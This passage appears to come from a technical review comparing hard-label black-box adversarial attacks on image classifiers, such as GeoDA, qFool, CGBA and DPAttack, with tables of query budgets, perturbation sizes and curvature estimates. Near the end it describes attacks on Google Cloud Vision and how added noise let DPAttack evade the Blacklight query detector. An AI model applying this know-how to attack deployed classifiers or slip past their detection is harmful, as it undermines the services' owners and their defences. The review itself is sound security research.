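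On CIFAR-10, where all attacks used the full space, GeoDA fell much further behind. Against PreActResNet-18, its median after 20,000 queries was 1.116, while HopSkipJump, the Tangent Attack, SurFree and CGBA all ended between 0.135 and 0.144. A shortage of probes cannot explain this gap, because on a flat boundary in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, GeoDA's last round of 5,822 probes would bring it to 1.35 times the minimum.

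### A closer start

The starting distance determines whether a curved boundary makes the straight search fail, so a better starting point is one repair. For targeted attacks, Reza and colleagues try the directions of K random images of the target class instead of the usual one. They search fully along the first direction, then test each further direction with a single query at the best distance so far. They run a binary search to shorten the distance only if that query returns the target label.

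With one image, the starting distance was about 85, and finding the starting point took about 20 queries. Using 50 images reduced the distance by more than 30 but took about 110 more queries. CGBA and CGBA-H both converged faster from the better start, even after counting those queries. Reza and colleagues note that other attacks could use the same trick, but they left it out of the main comparisons, where every attack began from the same random start.

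### Estimating curvature from labels

The attacker can also try to measure the bend. Sun builds on CGBA and does this with one extra binary search per round. After a semicircle search, the attacker has two boundary points in the plane, the old one and the new one. Sun assumes the boundary between them is a circular arc. Many circles, from nearly flat to tightly curved, pass through both points, and each has one point nearest to the image. As the curvature varies, this nearest point traces a curve from the new boundary point to the image.

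The attacker searches along that curve for the point where the label changes. Each point on the curve belongs to one circle, so the crossing gives both a closer adversarial image and an estimate of the curvature.

Sun rescales the current distance to 1 before calculating, so the estimate κ̂ is the current distance divided by the circle's radius, r_t/R. For a ball of radius 2 and a starting distance of 2.24, κ̂ = 1.12. GeoDA's search converges when this ratio is below 1 and drifts outwards or misses when it is above 1.

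Sun's comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks on standard networks, with 50 image pairs per setting, can therefore serve as a test of the straight search. The paper gives average logarithms, and the table converts them back. (They must be natural logarithms, since some averages exceed 3 although Sun drops any estimate above 1,000.)

| Dataset and distance from the image | Typical κ̂, untargeted | Typical κ̂, targeted |
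|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 to 2 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 to 3 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 to 4 | 0.44 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, 0 to 10 | 0.51 | 9.3 |
| ImageNet, 10 to 20 | 1.1 | 11 |
| ImageNet, 20 to 30 | 0.69 | 19 |
| ImageNet, 30 to 40 | 0.41 | 26 |

In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the attacker's distance from the image is 9 to 26 times the boundary's radius of curvature, so a search along the normal fails. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, this ratio is close to the limit of 1. Individual estimates of the ratio typically differed from the average by a factor of about three in one of Sun's CIFAR-10 experiments. If the ImageNet estimates vary as much, roughly a quarter of those within a distance of 10 from the image are above 1, as are about half of those between 10 and 20.

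On CIFAR-10 the untargeted values are well below 1, so GeoDA's poor results on that dataset are more likely due to badly sized probes than to its search. The comparison is loose because Sun used a different network.

### What the estimate measures

κ̂ describes the slice of the boundary that the attack sees, and this can be much more curved than the boundary itself. A plane that cuts a ball off-centre produces a smaller circle. If only a tenth of the length of the true normal lies in the plane, the circle's radius is about a tenth of the ball's. The attacker cannot know how oblique the slice is without knowing the normal.

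Sun's figures fit this explanation. In the main experiment, targeted attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network gave a typical κ̂ of 0.53 at distances between 1 and 2. A side experiment on a standard CIFAR-10 network gave 4.5 at the same distances and with the same 30 probes in the first round. The main experiment used CGBA's settings, which for CIFAR-10 means drawing probes from the full space. The side experiment drew them from a small low-frequency subspace, which would tilt the plane further from the true normal. Increasing the first round from 10 to 40 probes lowered κ̂ from 6.0 to 4.4. Sun suggests that better estimates point towards flatter regions, but less oblique slices would have the same effect.

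The method also detects a bend only where the boundary bulges toward the image, because every point on the search curve lies on the image's side of the line between the two boundary points. If the boundary wraps around the image, all of these points have the correct label, so the search ends where it began and κ̂ is near zero.

Comparisons between networks are safer if the slices are about equally oblique. For targeted attacks at distances of 30 to 40, a standard ResNet-50 had a typical κ̂ of 26, and three adversarially trained versions had between 1.2 and 2.2. Sun concludes that higher curvature goes with lower robustness. That pattern is clear between standard and adversarially trained networks, but not among the adversarially trained ones. Among three CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 perturbations, the most robust had higher curvature than the second most robust at every distance.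 Networks trained to withstand ordinary corruption, such as blur, had only slightly flatter boundaries than standard ones.

### What knowing the curvature gains

Sun's attack, CDBA, uses the same curve to pick a closer point in each round. To save queries, the attacker first runs a coarse semicircle search and tests one point on the curve. If that point has the right label, the boundary is nearly straight and the attacker finishes the ordinary semicircle search. Following the full curve sometimes led to poor local minima, so a step parameter α moves the path part of the way back towards a straight line. At α = 0 the search becomes the straight search used in CGBA-H.

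Sun tested CDBA on 100 targeted attacks against a standard ResNet-50, with these mean L2 distances:

| Attack | 250 queries | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 96.93 | 94.11 | 89.05 |
| CGBA-H | 82.78 | 74.13 | 63.91 |
| CDBA, α = 1 | 81.72 | 73.86 | 64.23 |
| CDBA, α = 0.75 | 82.25 | 73.85 | 62.78 |

At 1,000 queries, the better version of CDBA is 1.8% ahead of CGBA-H. Sun gives no measure of uncertainty, and a difference this small on 100 image pairs could be chance. The query budget also runs out while the perturbations are still very large, so the test doesn't show whether using curvature helps later, when the attacker is close to the image.

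Given the geometry, the gain should be small. An attacker who knows the curvature can find the best point in the plane, but CGBA-H already comes close to that point. Most of the true normal lies outside the plane, and only more labels or a better prior can bring the plane closer to the normal.

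## How do qFool and GeoDA compare with other hard-label attacks?

Rahmati and colleagues compared GeoDA with three other label-only attacks on ResNet-50, using 350 ImageNet images that the network classifies correctly. They left out the OPT attack because HopSkipJump already outperforms it. The table gives the median distance from the original image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack | L2, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | L-infinity, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
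|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 | 0.297 | 0.185 | 0.052 |
| qFool | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 | – | – | – |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| GeoDA, full space | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| GeoDA, subspace | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

An L2 distance of 11.76 corresponds to a typical change of 7.7 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, and 1.06 corresponds to a change of 0.7. The Boundary Attack's distance of 47.92 corresponds to a change of about 31, which is easy to see.

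Rahmati and colleagues write that HopSkipJump and GeoDA get closer as the number of queries grows. This is true of the absolute gap between their full-space L2 medians, but the relative gap is largest at the largest budget. HopSkipJump's median is 2.80 (24%) larger than GeoDA's at 1,000 queries, 0.66 (20%) larger at 5,000 and 0.79 (75%) larger at 20,000.

qFool is worse than HopSkipJump at 1,000 and 5,000 queries and better at 20,000. Its distance falls 6.7-fold between the last two budgets. On a flat boundary, four times as many probes would at most halve it, so at 5,000 queries something other than noisy labels must be holding qFool back, and curvature is the likeliest candidate.

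The small differences in the table deserve little weight because the paper gives no measure of uncertainty. If distances for individual images typically vary by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, which is a guess, a median over 350 images is uncertain by about 7%. GeoDA's 5% lead over qFool at 20,000 queries could then be due to chance.

### How much of the lead comes from the prior

The subspace row combines GeoDA's method with a prior that the boundary's normal consists mostly of low frequencies. HopSkipJump, as published, draws its probes from the full space, so its gap to that row includes a gain that any attack could get from the same prior. The full-space row separates the two effects. At both 1,000 and 5,000 queries, 44% of the reduction in distance from HopSkipJump to subspace GeoDA comes from the change of attack and 56% from the prior. At 20,000 queries, the change of attack accounts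 for 94%.

QEBA, which adds a subspace to HopSkipJump, would be a fairer comparison for the subspace row, but according to the dates in *Back in Black*, it came out eleven weeks after GeoDA.

Under L-infinity, the subspace prior shortens GeoDA's perturbation by 58% at 1,000 queries and by about two thirds at 20,000, by which point its gain under L2 has shrunk to 5%. The reason may be a weakness in the full-space attack. If the weights in the normal follow a bell curve, the L-infinity step should have a Euclidean length (here 388 times its L-infinity norm) about 25% greater than the L2 step's. The subspace medians fit this, at 5%, 24% and 15% greater, but the full-space medians are 1.75, 2.5 and 3.3 times as long. One explanation is that the true normal puts much of its weight on a minority of pixels, which a step along the signs cannot favour because it changes every pixel by the same amount.

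GeoDA also needs few successive iterations. At 20,000 queries, Rahmati and colleagues count 800 for the Boundary Attack, 42 for HopSkipJump, 14 for GeoDA and 3 for qFool. An attacker limited by time rather than queries would therefore prefer qFool or GeoDA.

### Two defects in the record

The same table includes the two white-box distances, 0.026 and 0.034, that are almost certainly squared lengths (see the qFool section). If they were plain lengths, GeoDA's full-space distance at 20,000 queries would be 41 times DeepFool's instead of 6.6 times.

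The other defect is in the query counts. In the supplement, Rahmati and colleagues repeat the main table's full-space medians (11.76, 3.35 and 1.06) but list them under smaller budgets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries, so one of the tables must be wrong. The main table's 6, 10 and 14 rounds match its larger budgets, since GeoDA's rule would give 4, 7 and 12 rounds for the smaller ones. But the distances could still have come from other runs.

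If the supplement is right, the main table understates GeoDA's performance, and GeoDA would have matched those distances with half the queries or fewer. In Reza and colleagues' run, however, GeoDA had fallen behind HopSkipJump by the 20,000-query mark. The ranking of the two attacks at large query budgets therefore depends on which GeoDA run one trusts.

The supplement also has the only figures for a second network, ResNet-101. Its median distances are 17.91, 6.38 and 1.87, which are 52%, 90% and 76% longer than on ResNet-50. Rahmati and colleagues describe this as almost the same trend, and the distances do fall at a similar rate. But the deeper network is clearly harder to attack, and without a white-box distance for it, a reader can't tell whether its boundary is farther away or harder to estimate.

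### What the 2021 survey adds

*Back in Black* covers 20 black-box attacks published since 2019. Seven of them use only labels: qFool, HopSkipJump, GeoDA, QEBA, RayS, SurFree and NonLinear-BA. The survey gathers the original papers' reported results on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so its entries for qFool and GeoDA are not an independent test.

The survey's more useful contribution is its warning that success rates from two papers are comparable only if the attacker could see the same information and both papers set the same limit on perturbation size. The survey also criticizes new attack papers for often failing to compare their attacks with other recent ones. This has not changed much, so it is hard to say how qFool and GeoDA compare with current attacks.

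### Searching for signs instead of a normal

Under L-infinity, GeoDA estimates the whole normal and then keeps only its signs. Newer attacks such as RayS search for the signs directly. RayS starts with a direction that raises every pixel value equally, then flips the sign of half the coordinates, then of a quarter, and so on, keeping a flip only if the boundary is closer in the new direction.

Suppose an image with four pixels lies at distance 1 from a flat boundary with normal w = (0.7, −0.1, 0.5, −0.5). If w · d is positive for a sign vector d, the boundary is at L-infinity distance 1/(w · d) along d.

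| Signs tried | w · d | Distance | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 0.6 | 1.67 | start |
| − − + + | −0.6 | never reached | no |
| + + − − | 0.6 | 1.67 | no |
| − + + + | −0.8 | never reached | no |
| + − + + | 0.8 | 1.25 | yes |
| + − − + | −0.2 | never reached | no |
| + − + − | 1.8 | 0.56 | yes |

The last row has the same signs as w and is the best possible. Flipping the second half made no difference because its two weights have opposite signs and cancel out. The search therefore works best when neighbouring pixels share a sign, as they often do in the gradients of image classifiers.

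Without such structure, searching for signs would be impractical. In a 2026 paper, Jun Liu and colleagues (not the Liu group behind qFool) prove how many random sign vectors are enough to find one with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient. For a 50% chance on CIFAR-10, the bound is 1.5 × 10¹³. (The paper prints 1.5¹³, which is only about 195.) On a flat boundary, averaging the labels of about 50 probes gives the same cosine.

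Their attack, DPAttack, improves on RayS in two ways. It begins with a better direction, which costs no queries to construct:

1. Cut the image into small blocks, for example 8 × 8 pixels, and apply the discrete cosine transform to each.
2. For every frequency, measure how much its coefficient varies from block to block.
3. Draw random noise with that same variation at each frequency, and transform it back into pixels.
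4. Keep only the signs.

Natural images vary most at low frequencies, so this resembles GeoDA's DCT prior, but fitted to each image. DPAttack then searches by flipping whole runs of neighbouring pixels that share a sign in the starting direction, and it splits a run only after trying to flip all of it. An ImageNet image has between 6,000 and 20,000 such runs, depending on the block size, compared with 150,528 pixel values.

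The starting direction alone is surprisingly good. On ResNet-50, the median L-infinity distance to the boundary is 0.069 along it and 0.341 along Gaussian noise. In GeoDA's table, HopSkipJump needed 1,000 queries to reach 0.062. The two papers used different images, but that can't explain such a large gap.

### Results on a convolutional network and a vision transformer

Jun Liu and colleagues did not run qFool or GeoDA, but their baselines include HopSkipJump and TtBA, which also estimate normals. The table gives the percentage of 200 ImageNet images on which an untargeted attack succeeded within an L-infinity distance of 0.05. ViT-B-32 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

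| Attack | ResNet-50, 50 queries | 500 | 5,000 | ViT-B-32, 50 queries | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0 | 20.5 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| TtBA | 0.0 | 19.0 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 76.0 |
| RayS | 16.5 | 70.5 | 100 | 10.5 | 56.5 | 95.5 |
| ADBA | 22.5 | 87.5 | 100 | 17.0 | 75.5 | 99.0 |
| DPAttack | 55.0 | 92.0 | 100 | 30.0 | 84.5 | 99.5 |

ADBA is a version of RayS that compares pairs of directions instead of measuring each distance exactly. The attacks that search for signs beat those that estimate normals at every budget on both networks. DPAttack's advantage over ADBA is greatest at small budgets and disappears by 5,000 queries.

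Most of the early advantage comes from the starting direction. On the vision transformer, replacing DPAttack's careful search with ADBA's changed the success rate by half a point at 50 queries and not at all at 100, but lowered it by 11 points at 300. GeoDA shows the same pattern in L2, where a good guess about the normal matters most when the attacker has few labels.

The HopSkipJump row looks too low. It gives a success rate of 21%, but GeoDA's table lists a median L-infinity distance of 0.031 for HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 at 5,000 queries, so at least half of the images must have been within 0.05. The L2 results have the same problem. With an L2 limit of 5 and 5,000 queries, Jun Liu and colleagues report success on 10% of the images for HopSkipJump and 34% for CGBA. Reza and colleagues found medians of 3.76 and 1.44 for the same attacks at that budget, which means success on more than half.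 Jun Liu and colleagues tuned HopSkipJump's batch size because its default of 100 probes makes success impossible with fewer than 100 queries, and settings that suit tiny budgets may work worse at larger ones. Whatever the cause, their baselines can't be used as a common reference for ranking GeoDA against DPAttack.

GeoDA's medians allow a rough comparison with DPAttack. Its full-space L-infinity median at 1,000 queries is 0.053, so slightly fewer than half of its images were within 0.05. DPAttack got more than half of its images within 0.05 using only 50 queries, and no plausible difference between the test images would explain a gap that large. GeoDA's subspace version reaches a much lower median of 0.022 at 1,000 queries, but the paper gives no result for it at 50 or 100.

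The case is much weaker under L2. With a limit of 5, DPAttack succeeds on 63.5% of images on ResNet-50 at 5,000 queries. GeoDA also succeeds on more than half of the images at that budget, since its median distances are 3.35 and 2.51, so the two attacks could be about equal. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 is also generous compared with the distances the L2 attacks reach. Changing every pixel value by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 19.4, which is larger than qFool's median at 1,000 queries. DPAttack is designed to find an acceptably small perturbation quickly, while qFool and GeoDA are designed to keep shrinking the perturbation.

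### Does DPAttack prefer curved boundaries?

Jun Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack's adversarial images lie where the curvature is higher, and suggest that this speeds up the attack. DPAttack's starting direction reaches points with an average "curvature" of 68,502, compared with 58,736 for Gaussian noise and 39,408 for ADBA's start. If these numbers were boundary curvatures, the radius of curvature would be around 0.00002 and the flatness assumption would not hold.

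As a proxy for the boundary's curvature, the paper uses the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's training loss with respect to the pixels. This eigenvalue can be large even when the boundary is flat. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−F)), where F is the score of the right class minus that of the wrong one. On the boundary F is zero, and if F is linear, the largest eigenvalue there is ‖∇F‖²/4. For the two-pixel classifier with F = 17 − 3a − 4b, this gives 25/4 = 6.25, although the boundary is a straight line.

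This comparison uses ResNet-50, a ReLU network, so the second derivatives of its scores are zero within each linear piece. The proxy therefore reflects only how steeply the scores change and how the network divides its confidence among the classes, so it doesn't measure whether the boundary bends. Starting points with a higher value probably lie where the scores change fast.

### Classifiers that defend themselves

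Adversarial training makes every attack in the paper less effective. Against a WideResNet-50 trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations of 8/255 (about 0.031), with 1,000 queries and a limit of 0.05, HopSkipJump succeeded on 10.5% of the images, TtBA on 3.5%, RayS on 44.5%, ADBA on 45% and DPAttack on 48.5%. At a limit of 0.03, close to what the network was trained for, ADBA succeeded on 26% and DPAttack on 27%. The flatter boundaries that adversarial training produces did not help HopSkipJump or TtBA here, though they ought to help attacks that estimate normals. This is presumably because the boundary is also farther away.

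Commercial services have been easy to attack. On Google Cloud Vision, DPAttack succeeded on every image tested within an L-infinity distance of 0.05 (12.75 on the 0–255 pixel scale), with a median of 21 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53%. qFool's two published examples on the same service took far more queries but changed the pixels far less than this limit allows, and an attacker still needs more queries to make the change invisible.

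Some defences add random noise to confuse the attacker. Jun Liu and colleagues tested two variants on ResNet-18, and DPAttack beat both on every image, averaging 29 queries on one and 20 on the other. But its perturbations had L2 lengths of about 28 and 29, two to three times GeoDA's full-space median at 1,000 queries on an undefended ResNet-50. Perturbations that large go well past the boundary, so a little noise rarely restores the correct label. These defences would be harder for GeoDA, because noisy labels disrupt its binary searches.

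Blacklight is a different kind of defence that checks the sequence of queries. It computes a fingerprint of each incoming image and raises an alarm when too many recent fingerprints match. With a budget of 100 queries against ViT-B-32, it detected HopSkipJump, TtBA, RayS and ADBA on every image, and it detected HopSkipJump after nine queries on average. It detected unmodified DPAttack on about three quarters of the images. After Jun Liu and colleagues added random noise to each direction DPAttack tried, Blacklight never detected it, and the attack succeeded on 43% of the images.

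These experiments did not test qFool or GeoDA against Blacklight, but both would probably fare no better than HopSkipJump. In each round they query hundreds or thousands of slightly altered copies of one boundary point, which is the pattern Blacklight looks for. It would also be hard for them to borrow DPAttack's remedy, which is to add enough noise that the queries look different from one another. DPAttack can tolerate that noise because it only has to learn whether a direction reaches the wrong-class region, whereas qFool and GeoDA can't because curvature limits how large their probes can be.
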